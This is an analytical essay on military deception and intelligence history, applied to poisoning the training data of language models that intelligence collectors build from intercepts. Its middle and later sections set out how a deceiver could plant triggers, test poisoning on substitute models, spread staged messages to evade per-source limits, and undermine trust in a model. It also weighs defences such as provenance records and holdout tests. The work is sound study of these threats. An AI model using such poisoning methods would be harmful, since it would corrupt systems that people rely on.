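Before its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Hamas appears to have kept its planning off the channels Israel monitored while using them to mislead. Days after the attack, the New York Times reported, citing Israeli officials, that Hamas members had given the impression in intercepted calls that they wanted to avoid another war so soon after the fighting of May 2021. Israeli intelligence was investigating whether the callers had staged the conversations. Later that month CNN reported, citing sources familiar with the intelligence, that a small group had planned the attack over two years using wired telephones in the tunnels under Gaza, and had avoided computers and mobile phones.

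Both reports rest on anonymous officials, some of whom had an interest in portraying the enemy as clever. A simpler explanation is that some callers may have sincerely thought no war was coming, because Hamas told very few people about the plan. The soldiers of the Soviet tank corps in 1942 likewise could not have revealed a plan nobody had told them. An Israeli listener would have heard the same words from sincere callers as from deceptive ones.

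The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack and judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. They dismissed accurate evidence much as Foreign Armies East did in June 1944.

The American strike on Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June 2025 is better documented, because the US military explained the deception the same day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some B-2 bombers had flown west over the Pacific as a decoy while seven others flew east towards Iran with minimal communications. Only a few planners knew about the decoy. People who follow military flights on public trackers and air traffic radio had reported the westward flight as a possible move to Guam, and news organisations then did the same.

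Caine added that Iran's fighters did not take off and that its missile defences appeared not to have seen the bombers. That does not show that the decoy worked, because B-2s are hard to detect and Israel had been attacking Iran's air defences for more than a week. The Americans also could not be sure that Iranian officers were watching the trackers or believed them. But the decoy took little effort, and people who habitually share flight data online would spread the false picture without being asked.

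### Attacks that leave no trace in the training data

A collector's model can learn only from what reached the collector. If a group plans an attack over a wire that nobody has tapped, the training data contain no example of what such planning sounds like, however many years of other conversations they include. Staged messages add false data that somebody may later find and remove, whereas silence adds nothing that could be found.

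Suppose a collector has 1,000 days of records on an enemy army, and the army attacked the day after 20 of them, so the chance of an attack on any given day is 2%. The collector wants a model that predicts attacks a day ahead.

If the army is careless, it sends radio messages about its preparations before 18 of the 20 attacks. The collector also hears similar messages on 12 days when no attack follows. Attacks follow 18 of the 30 days with such messages, so the model learns to estimate a 60% chance of attack on those days. Only two attacks follow the other 970 days, so its estimate for them is 0.2%.

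Now suppose the army goes silent before the same 18 attacks, and the collector also hears nothing on 12 other days, perhaps because of bad reception. The result depends on how the collector treats a day without messages.

| Before 18 of the 20 attacks, the army | The collector trains on | Attack days / all such days | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| transmits its preparations | all days | 18/30 | 60% when it hears them |
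| goes silent | days with traffic | 2/970 | 0.2% on every such day |
| goes silent | all days, including silent ones | 18/30 | 60% when it hears nothing |
| keeps sending routine traffic | all days | 20/1,000 | 2% every day |

The second row is the dangerous one, and it is easy to produce by accident. A collector that builds its training set from messages will have no entries for days without messages, so 18 of the 20 attacks drop out of the data. The model estimates the danger at a tenth of its true level, even though every message in the training set is genuine and every label is correct.

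The general rule is short. If a is the share of attack days that leave some traffic and q is the share of quiet days that do, then

odds in the training data = true odds × a / q

The true odds of an attack are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The share a is 2/20 = 0.1 and q is 968/980, about 0.99, so the odds in the data are 1 to 484. Collecting more data does not help as long as the army keeps the same habits. With ten times as many days, the estimate would still be 0.2%, but its standard error would fall from about 0.15 percentage points to 0.05, giving the collector more confidence in a wrong estimate.

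In the third row, the collector has recorded silence as an observation, and silence becomes as good a warning as the careless messages were. The Germans learned this about Soviet radio silence. The fourth row shows why the Soviets left operators and scripts behind. Routine traffic from an empty position makes the eve of an attack look like any other day, so a model can do no better than the average, 2%.

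An army gains most if it changes its behaviour after the collector has finished training the model. A model trained while the army was careless would then give its lowest estimate just before an attack, putting the chance of one at 0.2% after a day of routine traffic. The same happens if the collector discarded the silent days from the training data and the army then begins to fill its silences with routine traffic.

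This stretches the usual meaning of data poisoning, but its effect is close to that of targeted poisoning, and a test drawn from the same records would not reveal it. In the second row, a model that always answers "no attack" would be right on 968 of the 970 recorded days, or 99.8%. Methods that search a training set for suspicious examples, like the detector the Dutch researchers built for patched pictures, would have none to find.

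The collector can protect itself by starting from the attacks instead of the messages. Its own troops know when the enemy attacked them, so it can list all 20 attacks and check what it had intercepted before each. Finding no warning before 18 of them would show that the channel does not reliably carry warnings, and the collector could then look for another source or refuse to use the model for that purpose. This works for frequent attacks. If something has never happened before, the collector has no past cases to check, so it cannot tell whether a lack of warnings means a lack of danger.

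A language model makes the check harder, because nobody arranges its training text by day and result. From millions of tapped calls, it might learn how people in Gaza talk and that Hamas did not want a war, without any call in which the few who knew otherwise discussed their plans. No public source shows whether the calls that Hamas reportedly staged entered any training set, including that of Unit 8200's model. If nobody was tapping the wires in the tunnels, the archive lacks what the planners said on them, whether or not the calls above ground were staged.

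Repetition can have a similar effect without any secrecy. The National Interest's article on Soviet deception argues that Russia and China hold so many sudden exercises and build-ups that their opponents get used to them. Exercises that end without an attack affect a model in the same way as the staged requests for bridging equipment. If the careless army held 150 of them, the model's warning would fall from 60% (18/30) to 10% (18/180).

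A deceiver who wants to keep his preparations out of the record has to hide them before almost every attack, including small ones where speed matters more than surprise, because each lapse gives the collector an example of what his preparations look like. He also has to run his army by courier or wire. Hamas could plan one attack that way over two years with a small group, but an army that has to respond to events every day will eventually need its radios.

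## Finding out whether the deception is believed

An army that stages messages has to check its own discipline, as it would if it went silent, but it also has to find out how the enemy interpreted them, because it will send its troops where it thinks the enemy is not looking. The British could often find out because they read much of what German intelligence wrote about its own agents.

### One report on its way to Berlin

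Abwehr stations abroad radioed their agents' reports to Berlin. They encrypted much of this traffic on a version of Enigma, the German cipher machine, whose rotors moved in a more complicated pattern than those in the army's version. According to HistoryNet, a popular history website, Dilly Knox of Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had worked out its wiring by the end of 1941 with pencil and paper, without ever seeing one of the machines. His section decrypted 140,000 of these messages over the next three and a half years.

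Many of the German intelligence messages that British codebreakers decrypted repeated agents' reports, so MI5 could compare what its double agents had sent with what Berlin received. The repetition also helped the codebreakers, because they sometimes already knew the wording of a message they were trying to read.

Decrypts let the British follow one report by Juan Pujol, later the agent Garbo, most of the way to its effect. Pujol was then writing in Lisbon without MI5's help. He posted his letters there but had told the Germans that an airline employee carried them from England. In February 1942 British officers noticed some wildly inaccurate reports about convoys in the traffic from Madrid to Berlin, one of which claimed that there were men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine. On 2 April Bletchley decrypted Madrid's signal passing on Pujol's report of a convoy from Liverpool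 to Malta. Almost immediately, the German navy sent orders to intercept the convoy over its own Enigma circuits.

The British now knew that Madrid had thought the report worth forwarding, that it had reached the navy and that the navy had acted on it. Pujol, who had invented the report, knew only what his handlers chose to tell him. The British smuggled him to England on 24 April, and from then on his reports went through the Twenty Committee.

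By 1944 Garbo's British handlers had replaced the 3-watt radio supplied by the Germans with a 600-watt American military transmitter. If Madrid failed to react to one of his messages, they could at least rule out a weak signal as the reason.

### Payments, parcels and questions

B1a also judged an agent's standing by the questions the Germans asked him, what they said when they met him and how much they paid him. Masterman thought payment was a rough but very good test. By August 1944 the Germans had sent Garbo about £20,000, nearly a quarter of all they paid to controlled agents during the war. They had also given him a cipher that some of their own stations were using, which they would hardly have done if they had suspected he was working for the British.

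Parcels were harder to interpret. Like the supplies for Scherhorn's imaginary force, they showed that the Germans thought a case worth a flight, but not that they believed every report. In February 1943 the Germans dropped a transmitter and £200 by parachute in Aberdeenshire for Mutt and Jeff, two controlled agents who often reported threats to Norway. At the end of May they dropped £400 and some sabotage equipment in the wrong place, and the agents did not acknowledge it. The Germans flew again with another £400, another radio and more equipment, most of it captured from the British. Yet Mutt and Jeff's reputation was always a little doubtful, because the invasions of Norway never came.

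In August the British staged an explosion at a power station in Bury St Edmunds so that the two agents could claim it as their work, and German radio announced that it had killed more than 150 workmen. The broadcast was weaker evidence of belief than the parcels, since a propagandist may exaggerate a story whether or not he believes it.

The questions the Germans didn't ask could be as useful as the ones they did. Before the Normandy landings they sent no detailed questions about the fuel pipelines or artificial harbours the Allies were preparing, and the British concluded that they knew little or nothing about either. That conclusion depended on MI5's control of all the German spies in Britain, because the Germans might have put the questions to any others.

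It sometimes took a long time to find out whether the Germans believed a deception. In March 1944 they gave Bronx a code for warning them of the invasion by telegram. She was to ask her bank in Lisbon for money for her dentist, and the sum would show where the Allies would land. She added a doctor and a physician to the code so that she could also show how sure she was. On 15 May she asked for £50 for the dentist, which meant she had definite news of a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. When the Allies landed in Normandy, the Germans kept an armoured division near Bordeaux for a time instead of sending it north.

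In March 1945, expecting new landings, the Germans wrote to ask her for another warning in a similar code. The request shows that her false warning had not destroyed their trust in her, but not that her telegram had kept the division at Bordeaux, since other Allied deceptions threatened the same coast.

### How the answers changed the plan

Brutus had run a secret organisation in France until the Germans arrested him in November 1941. After eight and a half months in prison he appeared to come round to their side, and they let him "escape" to England to spy for them. He told the British the truth when he arrived. But the Germans knew he had worked against them in France, and the British feared that the Germans would expect him to change sides again once he had lived in England for a while. German officers might then look for the attack wherever he said it would not come.

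The W Board accepted the double agent Brutus in January 1943 on the understanding that, as far as possible, the British would not use him for operational deception. A year later, secret sources showed that the Germans trusted him, and after much hesitation the board changed its mind. Brutus then supplied much of the false order of battle for the Normandy landings. Without evidence from the German side, the British would have had to either keep him out of the deception or use him without knowing whether the Germans believed him.

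Decrypts were better evidence than the Germans' messages to the agents. A handler who suspected an agent could go on praising him, but a signal from Madrid to Berlin was not meant for the agent to see. The British still had to consider who had written each signal. Garbo and Tricycle were the most highly regarded agents in early 1944, but their relative standing rose and fell, probably in part because their handlers were promoting them.

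Garbo's message of 9 June drew several replies within days. Paris told Madrid that Field Marshal Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, thought one item about the Guards Armoured Division especially important. According to Ricklefs, Rundstedt also cited Garbo's reports in discussions with Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command. Berlin told Madrid that Himmler, the head of the SS, appreciated Garbo's work, and asked for more effort to learn in good time where the troops in south-east England were going. On 11 June Berlin reported that later events had confirmed all Garbo's reports from the past week.

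The question about the troops was more useful to the deceivers than the praise, because Berlin could only ask where the troops were going if it believed that they existed and had not yet left. The plan already provided for invented formations to replace the real ones as they crossed to France, so this evidence of belief was a reason to carry on. In the National Security Agency's version of the minefield story, by contrast, the lack of any reaction changed Tate's next message.

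Captured papers showed more fully what the Germans had believed, but they came later. A German map of the British order of battle on 15 May 1944, which the Allies later captured in Italy, showed that the Germans had completely accepted the imaginary formations. In France the Allies found a booklet for German field commanders with coloured drawings of the badges of invented divisions. Since no soldiers belonged to these divisions, the drawings must ultimately have come from the deceivers.

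### Starkey and a silence that Eaker misread

In Operation Starkey, in September 1943, the Allies pretended they were about to land near Calais. They wanted to draw German fighters into air battles on Allied terms and to discourage the Germans from sending reinforcements to Italy, where the Allies were landing at Salerno.

The British had the same sources of feedback during Starkey as before, though it is sometimes cited as a deception without feedback. Garbo sent the Germans most of the story, and Knox's section had been reading Abwehr Enigma for well over a year. HistoryNet's account attributes Starkey's failure mainly to an inadequate display of force. The navies would not risk battleships on a diversion, and the Allies needed most of their landing craft elsewhere. Churchill had doubted from the start that there was "enough substance" in the plan. The German coastal guns did not fire,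 the fighters did not come up in strength, and over the year the Germans moved ten divisions out of northern France.

General Ira Eaker, who commanded the American Eighth Air Force, had suffered heavy bomber losses for months and was under pressure to produce results. He concluded that the German fighters had stayed away because they were no longer able to fight, and his superior, General Arnold, was soon equally hopeful. Between 8 and 14 October Eaker sent bombers deep into Germany without fighter escort and lost 148 of them.

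Suppose Eaker had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the German fighter force was crippled. If it was, it would probably have stayed away from Starkey, say nine times out of ten. But it might also have stayed away because the Germans did not believe in the landing or were busy in Italy, say six times out of ten. Its absence should then have raised his estimate to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

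The figures are hypothetical, but they show how little he could learn from the silence. The decrypts could show that the Germans had received a story and trusted the agent who sent it, but could not easily show why a squadron had stayed on the ground.

Masterman judged the deceptions of 1943 broadly successful because they made the Germans anxious about where the Allies would attack next. That effect is hard to verify, and in Starkey's case the departure of ten German divisions from France is evidence against it. His claim that the agents had kept their reputations is better supported.

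Plan Premium, in 1944, is a better example of deceiving an enemy without feedback. Mullet, a controlled agent who had once worked in insurance in Belgium, reported that the British government had asked his company for everything it knew about factories around Calais. His reports went to Hamlet, who passed them to German intelligence in Brussels. Hamlet stopped working for Brussels in April, and the British never learned whether the hint had any effect. Masterman thought it well worth trying anyway. It took little effort, and the Allies would not have changed their plans if it had failed.

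### What the deceiver can see of a trained model

If an army now staged messages for an enemy that collects them to train a model, it would have no obvious equivalent to most of the wartime sources of feedback.

| What the British could see | What it told them | What an army can see if the collector trains a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports repeated to Berlin | The message had arrived and somebody had passed it on | Nothing, unless the army can read the collector's internal traffic |
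| Comments on an agent | How far the Germans trusted him | Nothing, and the model may not record which net a message came from |
| Questions to an agent | What the Germans wanted to know and what they already believed | Nothing, because training does not involve asking the sender anything |
| Money, ciphers and parcels | What the Germans were willing to spend on him | Nothing |
| Troop movements | The story might have changed a decision | The same, but perhaps months later |

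The delay makes the last row much less useful than it was in 1944. Hitler cancelled orders within hours of seeing Garbo's message. A collector might not train its next model until months after it recorded a staged message, and it might never use the message. If the collector then moves a brigade, the model may have caused the move, but a photograph or a general's hunch may have caused it instead.

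For the deception to work, the collector must keep the messages, train a model on them and finish training before the operation. The model must learn what the deceiver intended and retain it through later training, and an officer must act on its output. If each of these six steps had an independent 70% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. In practice the steps are not independent, and a deceiver would have to guess the figures. The British could often see where a report had got stuck and send another. A deceiver who sees no change in the collector's behaviour doesn't know whether to send more messages, send different ones or wait.

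The deceiver could test the model by making small movements and watching the collector's reaction. Suppose he has tried to teach the model to treat messages containing a certain phrase as routine. The collector normally sends a drone after 60% of the movements it hears about, but would do so after only 30% if the model classified them as routine. He starts with even odds that the poisoning has worked. Each movement that draws a drone halves the odds, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If the poisoning has worked, he will need about 16 movements to reach odds of 20 to 1.

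If the collector's officers follow the model only half the time, the drones appear after 45% of the movements, and the deceiver needs about 66 tests. The tests also partly undo the poisoning if the collector labels messages by what happens next, because each one pairs the phrase with a real movement. By the formula used earlier for contradictory messages, with 250 staged examples and 16 tests the model would give the false answer 94% of the time after its next training. With 66 tests, it would do so 79% of the time.

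People who poison public models have much better feedback. Tay's users could read its replies immediately. Anyone can question a model that is free to download, and researchers found Russian propaganda in one by doing so. An army under surveillance knows that the collector is recording its messages, but it cannot question the model trained on them.

The army might still recognise its own inventions, as the Allies did in the booklet of badges. If a place name that exists only in a staged message turns up in an enemy order, the order drew on that message. But an analyst could have read the message directly, so the name would not show that a model had learned anything.

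### Testing on a substitute

Hershkovitz lists the usual measures of a poisoning attack, including the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. Researchers can calculate it because they can run the poisoned model. A deceiver without access to the collector's model would have to train a substitute on data he thinks is similar and measure the effect there. The test is useful only if the same messages would have the same effect on the real model.

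The strongest evidence that a test on one model carries over to another is that 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size Souly and colleagues tried. A test on their smallest model would have predicted the result for the largest, which is encouraging for a deceiver who cannot afford a large model. But Souly and colleagues trained all the models themselves in much the same way. A collector might start from someone else's model, use different languages or remove repeated messages, and the deceiver would have to guess at these choices.

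Other results suggest that testing on a substitute model could mislead the deceiver. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that larger models put extra trust in reliable sources. A deceiver who tested a very small model would have missed this and concluded that building up a reliable source was pointless. In Tian and Rizoiu's work, the planted falsehoods had little effect on the program that used the models' answers, so a deceiver who only questioned the models directly would have greatly overestimated the effect. The deceiver has to copy both the collector's model and the way the collector uses it.

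The deceiver must also know whether the effect survives later training. Clean examples never contradict a secret trigger, but Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor still weakened with further clean training, probably because clean examples change many of the same parameters. A collector may also train its model to be an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive that.

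How much this matters depends on how the collector updates its model. If it continues training an old model on each month's new intercepts, the effect of last year's staged messages may fade. If it trains from scratch on its whole archive every time, the new model learns from the staged messages again. An army can keep sending staged messages over a monitored radio net, whereas the planners of Mincemeat could use their corpse only once. But the longer the army repeats a phrase, the more chances the collector has to notice it.

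Hershkovitz warns that poisoning can lie dormant until a crisis or a trigger activates it, leaving the defender unsure whether a model is clean. The attacker may be just as unsure whether the trigger works. He won't know until he needs it unless he tests it beforehand, and frequent tests may lead the collector to find it.

### Whether a general attack needs an answer

Knowing whether the deception is believed matters less to a deceiver who only wants to make the model worse. He doesn't need it to place a division at Dover, and he doesn't care which errors it makes. He can send contradictory messages and meaningless radio traffic in the hope of degrading it, and if that fails he has lost only some radio time.

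MI5 made a similar argument in 1944. The deception planners wanted to use only the safest agents for the Normandy landings, and at one point only Garbo's network. MI5 replied that minor agents could also help, if only by confusing the Germans with a mass of material. The planners agreed to keep the minor agents working but to send the important lies through the best ones.

The same people were much less comfortable with confusion they did not control. Some British officers argued that Ostro, a German source who invented his reports, would waste the enemy's effort, though most of the Twenty Committee thought him dangerous because he might name the real landing area by chance. They considered various schemes to get rid of him, but none succeeded.

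A degraded model carries the same risk. In the earlier three-beach example, a defender whose degraded model gave him no idea where to expect the landing would spread his divisions evenly. That would help an attacker who landed at A, but one who had chosen the weakly held beach C would face four divisions instead of about two. General confusion mainly helps a side whose enemy would otherwise have guessed right, and a side needs some information about what the enemy believes to know whether that is the case.

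A general attack is not necessarily easier to carry out, either. In the Dutch vehicle experiment, serious damage required a larger share of false labels than an army could hope to supply to a collector with many other sources. If the collector finds the damage in its own tests, it may also go back to human analysts without the deceiver knowing.

A general attack needs less feedback, mostly because the deceiver risks less on it. If he plans his operation as though the model were working properly, he can do without knowing whether the attack worked, as the Allies could with Plan Premium. If he moves troops on the assumption that the model will miss them, he needs evidence as good as the British had for Garbo, which the training process won't give him.

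## When the listener suspects deception

Masterman ended his report disturbed by the thought that the Germans might have turned Britain's spies, as the British had turned Germany's. He considered the Germans at least as skilled at espionage, and he did not know what British agents in Germany had achieved. While British officers were checking whether the Germans still trusted Britain's double agents, German officers in the occupied Netherlands were controlling almost every agent whom another British service sent there, and they did so for about two years.

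### The radio game in the Netherlands

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, parachuted the Dutch radio operator Huub Lauwers into the Netherlands in November 1941. The Germans caught him the following March. They already understood the British cipher, because SOE depended on MI6 for its ciphers and they had arrested an MI6 agent carrying many coded messages. Major Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr could therefore use Lauwers and his radio to deceive London.

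SOE required its operators to put two deliberate errors, called security checks, into every message, so that their absence would reveal a captured operator. After his capture, Lauwers left them out. He also began messages with the letters CAU and ended them with GHT, to spell "caught". London ignored these signs and sent the agents and weapons he asked for, and the Germans met them on landing. They captured 54 agents, of whom four survived.

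Suppose that a free operator forgets his checks in one message out of five, while a captured one always leaves them out. Five messages in a row without checks then multiply the odds of capture by 5⁵, or more than 3,000. But that assumes the omissions are independent. If one free operator in twenty never bothers with checks at all, no number of omissions can multiply the odds by more than 20. An officer who thought Lauwers was careless could explain every missing check that way, but even a twentyfold increase should have made London test him.

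Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later said he had also noticed that the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes. Agents in other countries made them because they worked in haste and fear, so he suspected that German cryptographers were writing the Dutch messages. He sent one operator a garbled message that no ordinary agent could have deciphered, and the reply showed that somebody had read it. Marks described a radio operator who signed off with HH, for Heil Hitler, the usual German closing, and immediately got HH back. In January 1943 he reported that the Germans probably held nearly all the Dutch agents, but SOE's leaders did nothing for months.

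The Royal Air Force noticed that its aircraft always reached the Dutch dropping zones unopposed and came under fire on the way home. It lost twelve on these return flights in less than a year, and stopped flying agents to the Netherlands after May 1943.

That autumn two captured agents escaped, and they eventually reached London and told the truth. Giskes had already sent a message, supposedly from another agent, claiming that the two men now worked for Germany. The British locked them up until after the Normandy landings. In April 1944 Giskes ended the deception with a message mocking SOE for trying to do business in the Netherlands without him.

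### Why the warnings failed

Hugh van der Mandele, a Dutch economist who has written about the affair, suggests that psychologists would diagnose tunnel vision rather than stupidity, meaning a reluctance to consider alternatives to a favoured explanation. He points out that other SOE sections also failed to notice that the Germans were using their radios. He adds that until March 1943 SOE's only other major successes were its secret armies in France and its attack on the heavy-water plant in Norway. The air force already regarded SOE's flights as a distraction from bombing Germany, and admitting that the Dutch network was false would probably have weakened SOE's claim to aircraft.

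Masterman credited British success partly to his colleagues' integrity, whereas personal interest in their agents had clouded German officers' judgement. The Dutch case suggests that integrity isn't enough, because even honest SOE officers could dislike the idea that their network had collapsed.

The Germans also had warnings. Late in 1943 Britain sent home some Germans it had interned on the Isle of Man, and an informer revealed that internees there had been exchanging secret signals with a camp that held captured spies. MI5 investigated and concluded that an account of Jeff's case had almost certainly reached Germany, and that Tate had probably been exposed too. Nothing happened, and Masterman guessed that the reports never reached anyone in authority, or that German officers only partly believed them. More than a year later the German navy still trusted Tate's information about minefields.

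The German officer whom the British called Artist could have exposed their double agents. He worked for the Abwehr in Lisbon but secretly helped the British, and he told them enough about Garbo that MI5 could have arrested Garbo if he had been a real German spy. If Artist defected, the Germans would expect MI5 to arrest every agent he knew about, and would conclude that any who kept transmitting were under British control. Garbo's case officer was worried enough to recommend keeping Garbo out of the Normandy deception. In May 1944 the Germans lured Artist out of Portugal and took him to Germany. The British shut down Tricycle's case, but the invasion began before the Germans had worked out what Artist knew.

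A suspicious collector could copy this test by letting the other side learn that it has found a source, then checking whether the source carries on. The test works less well on people who already expect to be recorded. A family in Gaza may know its telephone is tapped and keep using it because it has no other.

### A source whom neither side controlled

According to The National Archives' *Paul Georg FIDRMUC, alias FIDERMUTZ, RANTZAU, codename OSTRO*, the catalogue entry for his MI5 file, Ostro was a freelance Abwehr agent in Lisbon. He based his many reports on gossip, speculation and the press. The British read them in decrypted German signals and at first were not worried, because most were inaccurate. In the months before the Normandy landings, however, his reports came close enough to the truth to alarm the British, so they looked for ways to get rid of him.

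The Germans could have used Ostro to check MI5's agents. If he and Garbo disagreed, at least one of them had to be wrong, but the Germans could not tell which from the disagreement alone. The British feared that Berlin would prefer Ostro.

Suppose that the invasion could come in any of three places, that a genuine agent names the right one 80% of the time, and that an agent who invents his reports guesses at random. One correct answer multiplies the odds that an agent is genuine by 0.8/0.333 = 2.4, and three in a row multiply them by about 14. But if an intelligence service employs 27 such inventors, on average one will guess right three times in a row, and his officers may promote him for it.

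Ostro was not working for the British, so a German investigation into enemy control would have cleared him. A collector's archive may contain similar fabrications from callers who boast or informants who invent reports for money. A model trained on the archive learns from their claims in the same way it learns from staged ones.

### Messages that cost nothing

Suppose an attacker will land at Calais or Normandy, and the defender can guard only one. The attacker succeeds if he lands at the other. Before landing, he can send the defender any message he likes without penalty.

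If a landing at Calais were even slightly more likely after a message naming it, the defender could guard the right place more than half the time by believing the message. If a landing there were less likely, he could do the same by guarding Normandy. In either case, the attacker would do better to choose his messages at random. Between two fully rational opponents, the defender therefore learns nothing from the message, and the attacker succeeds half the time whatever he sends.

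In 2003 the economist Vincent Crawford published a model that begins with the Allied choice between Calais and Normandy and explains why lying can still work. Some players follow simple rules, such as believing what they hear, while others are fully rational and know that simpler players exist. The table shows a much simpler version in which the two beaches are equally valuable and only the defender may be naive. The attacker doesn't know whether the defender believes the message, reads it "in reverse", as Masterman's committee feared the Germans might, or is fully rational.

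| Believes it | Reads it in reverse | Fully rational | What a fully rational defender does | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | Ignores the message | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | Guards the named beach one time in three | 50% |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | Always guards the other beach | 70% |

In the second row, the rational defenders guard the named beach just often enough (0.3 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.5) to make lying pointless, which also protects the naive defenders. In the third row, there are too few rational defenders to do this, so the attacker always lies. He never fools a rational defender, but he usually meets a defender who believes him. Crawford's fuller model has both outcomes. In the reduced version, the attacker gains by lying once the chance of meeting a believer passes one half.

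A language model trained on raw intercepts resembles a listener who believes them. A model trained on what happened after each message learns how messages and events were related in the past. If an army had always lied about its target, the model would learn to rule out any target the army named, and the army could then mislead it by naming the real one.

The argument applies only to messages that the sender loses nothing by sending. A true report that harms the sender's own side can still carry information, and the collector has to judge how much truth a liar would give away.

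### Six accurate reports and one disaster

Suppose a collector thinks there is a 30% chance that a source is under enemy control. The collector believes that a genuine source is accurate in 80% of its reports and disastrously wrong in 2%, while a controlled source is disastrously wrong in 12%. The source sends six accurate reports, then one that leads the collector to send a division to the wrong place. The collector's conclusion about the source depends on how often it thinks a controlled source would report accurately.

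| Assumed accuracy of a controlled source | Chance of control at the start | After six accurate reports | After the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 72% | 30% | 19% | 58% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% | 72% |

Each accurate report multiplies the odds of control by the assumed accuracy divided by 80%, and the disaster multiplies them by 12/2 = 6. The collector in the first row assumes that an enemy would rarely let the truth through, so after six accurate reports it barely reacts to losing the use of a division. It would need three such disasters to think control more likely than not. The collector in the last row assumes that an enemy would build up a source with true reports, as MI5 did, so one disaster is enough to change its mind.

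A warning that deception exists changes the 30%, but the six reports can cancel that change if the collector still underestimates how much truth an enemy will give away. The handler's interests can also change the other figures. If he tells himself that honest sources make disastrous errors 6% of the time, the disaster only doubles the odds, and the collector in the second row ends up at 31%.

### What the collector can do

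Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will happen and that no single defence will stop it. He sets the modest aim of knowing where data came from, how far to trust it and what to do when that trust fails.

The easiest defence is to record the source and date of each item and keep that record through translation and training. Hershkovitz wants agencies to require this when they build a dataset, not just when they deploy a model. If the collector comes to doubt a source, it can use the record to find everything else from that source. The record doesn't reveal that a message is false, since Hamburg knew exactly which agent had sent each report and was still deceived. Labelling every training example with its source also creates a security risk, because more engineers learn what the service can intercept. And if the model learns from the labels which sources are reliable,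 as in the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, it may put more trust in a deceiver who starts by sending accurate reports.

To learn whether a message is true, the collector needs evidence the deceiver can't supply. Suppose it compares a random 5% of its military intercepts with photographs, radar or reports from its own patrols. If its archive contains 100 staged messages, it has a 99% chance of checking at least one. But if these sources can test only 20 of them, the chance of checking a testable one falls to 64%, and no photograph can test a false statement of intentions. Aircraft and satellites used to check old messages are unavailable for other work. The collector also has to believe the result. The Germans had bearings showing that their V-1s were falling short, but somebody decided the bearings must be wrong.

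A listener who never transmits can't send a garbled message the way Marks did, but can create an event that a real headquarters would mention. If a drone circles over a supposed brigade and nobody on its radio net reports it, the listener may be hearing a recording. This test takes little effort, although it shows the enemy which brigade the listener is interested in.

As another defence, the collector can test the model on cases that were kept out of training and whose outcome its own troops saw. However, the test score is too coarse to reveal a targeted attack. If the model scores about 90% on 1,000 cases, chance alone moves the score by roughly one percentage point, while a planted error affecting one case moves it by a tenth of a point.

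The collector may have no such cases for a war that hasn't happened yet. In 2020, Jacob Simpson argued in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that much of the training data for future battlefield AI would have to come from simulations, which engineers would build on intelligence assessments of the enemy. A rival who distorted those assessments would be "encouraging them to poison their own data". A test set from the same simulations would contain the same mistakes, so the model would pass. Simpson thought a system that kept learning would correct itself once real fighting began, but its errors might already have done harm in the first days.

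The collector can also limit how many messages it takes from any one source, though the results can be surprising. Suppose it has 1,000 messages from each of 100 honest nets, plus 250 that the enemy has staged.

| Rule | Staged messages kept | Honest messages kept | Staged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 250 | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 50 per net, all staged messages on one net | 50 | 5,000 | 1.0% |
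| 50 per net, staged messages spread over ten nets | 250 | 5,000 | 4.8% |

The limit works if the enemy uses a single net to plant a secret trigger, because it allows him only 50 examples, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. It backfires if he spreads his messages across many nets, as the American battalion in south-east England did with its 17 teams. The collector then throws away 95% of its honest data and keeps all the staged messages. Limiting each group of nets that share a commander or a location would be safer, but the collector has to identify the groups correctly, and the enemy will try to make his nets look unrelated.

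If the collector keeps the original recordings, it can train a new model without a doubtful source instead of trying to repair the old one with immature methods. It can also listen for a voice or a background noise that the transcripts left out. Storage is cheap, since ten million seven-minute calls, compressed to 8,000 bits a second, take up about four terabytes and fit on one hard drive. But the collector still has to pay for the new training run, and has to use the old model or none until the run finishes. It also has to keep the private conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything for years, because nobody knows in advance which recordings will matter.

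None of these defences helps if the people using the model accept its answers without question. Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable answers, so that their superiors can see how they respond. SOE had the evidence it needed to discover the Dutch deception, and an exercise like this might have shown that its officers would ignore such evidence.

### When doubt does the damage

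The Dutch radio game continued to harm the British after they discovered it, because they came to distrust the Dutch resistance as a whole. When the British 1st Airborne Division landed near Arnhem in September 1944, it had orders not to cooperate with the resistance, which could have given it badly needed intelligence and a means of communication. The division had to withdraw after heavy losses. It might have failed even with the resistance's help, but Giskes's deception was still keeping the British from using an honest source months after he had stopped transmitting.

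A collector can lose a model in the same way. Suppose its model is right 90% of the time, its analysts working without the model are right 70% of the time, and a poisoned model would be right only 40% of the time. If p is the chance that the model is poisoned, using it is worthwhile as long as

0.9(1 − p) + 0.4p > 0.7

which means p must be below 40%. If poisoning would make the model wrong every time it mattered, the limit falls to about 22%. An enemy who can push the collector's estimate of p above the limit makes it stop using a sound model and lose 20 points of accuracy, without planting anything. He might do this with a leaked memo about a poisoning programme that doesn't exist. The collector can't easily prove that the memo is false, since a clean test score is also what it would expect from a well-hidden backdoor.

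Distrusting the intercepts can do as much harm as distrusting the model. In June 1944 German intelligence dismissed real evidence of the Soviet build-up in Belorussia as a deception, and was worse off than if it had believed the evidence.

### Arguments over poisoning as a weapon

Simpson argues that the central goal of deception should be to make the enemy lose trust in its own system. He thinks one successful deception might damage that trust permanently, and that an enemy who second-guesses every recommendation will be slower and make little use of its system.

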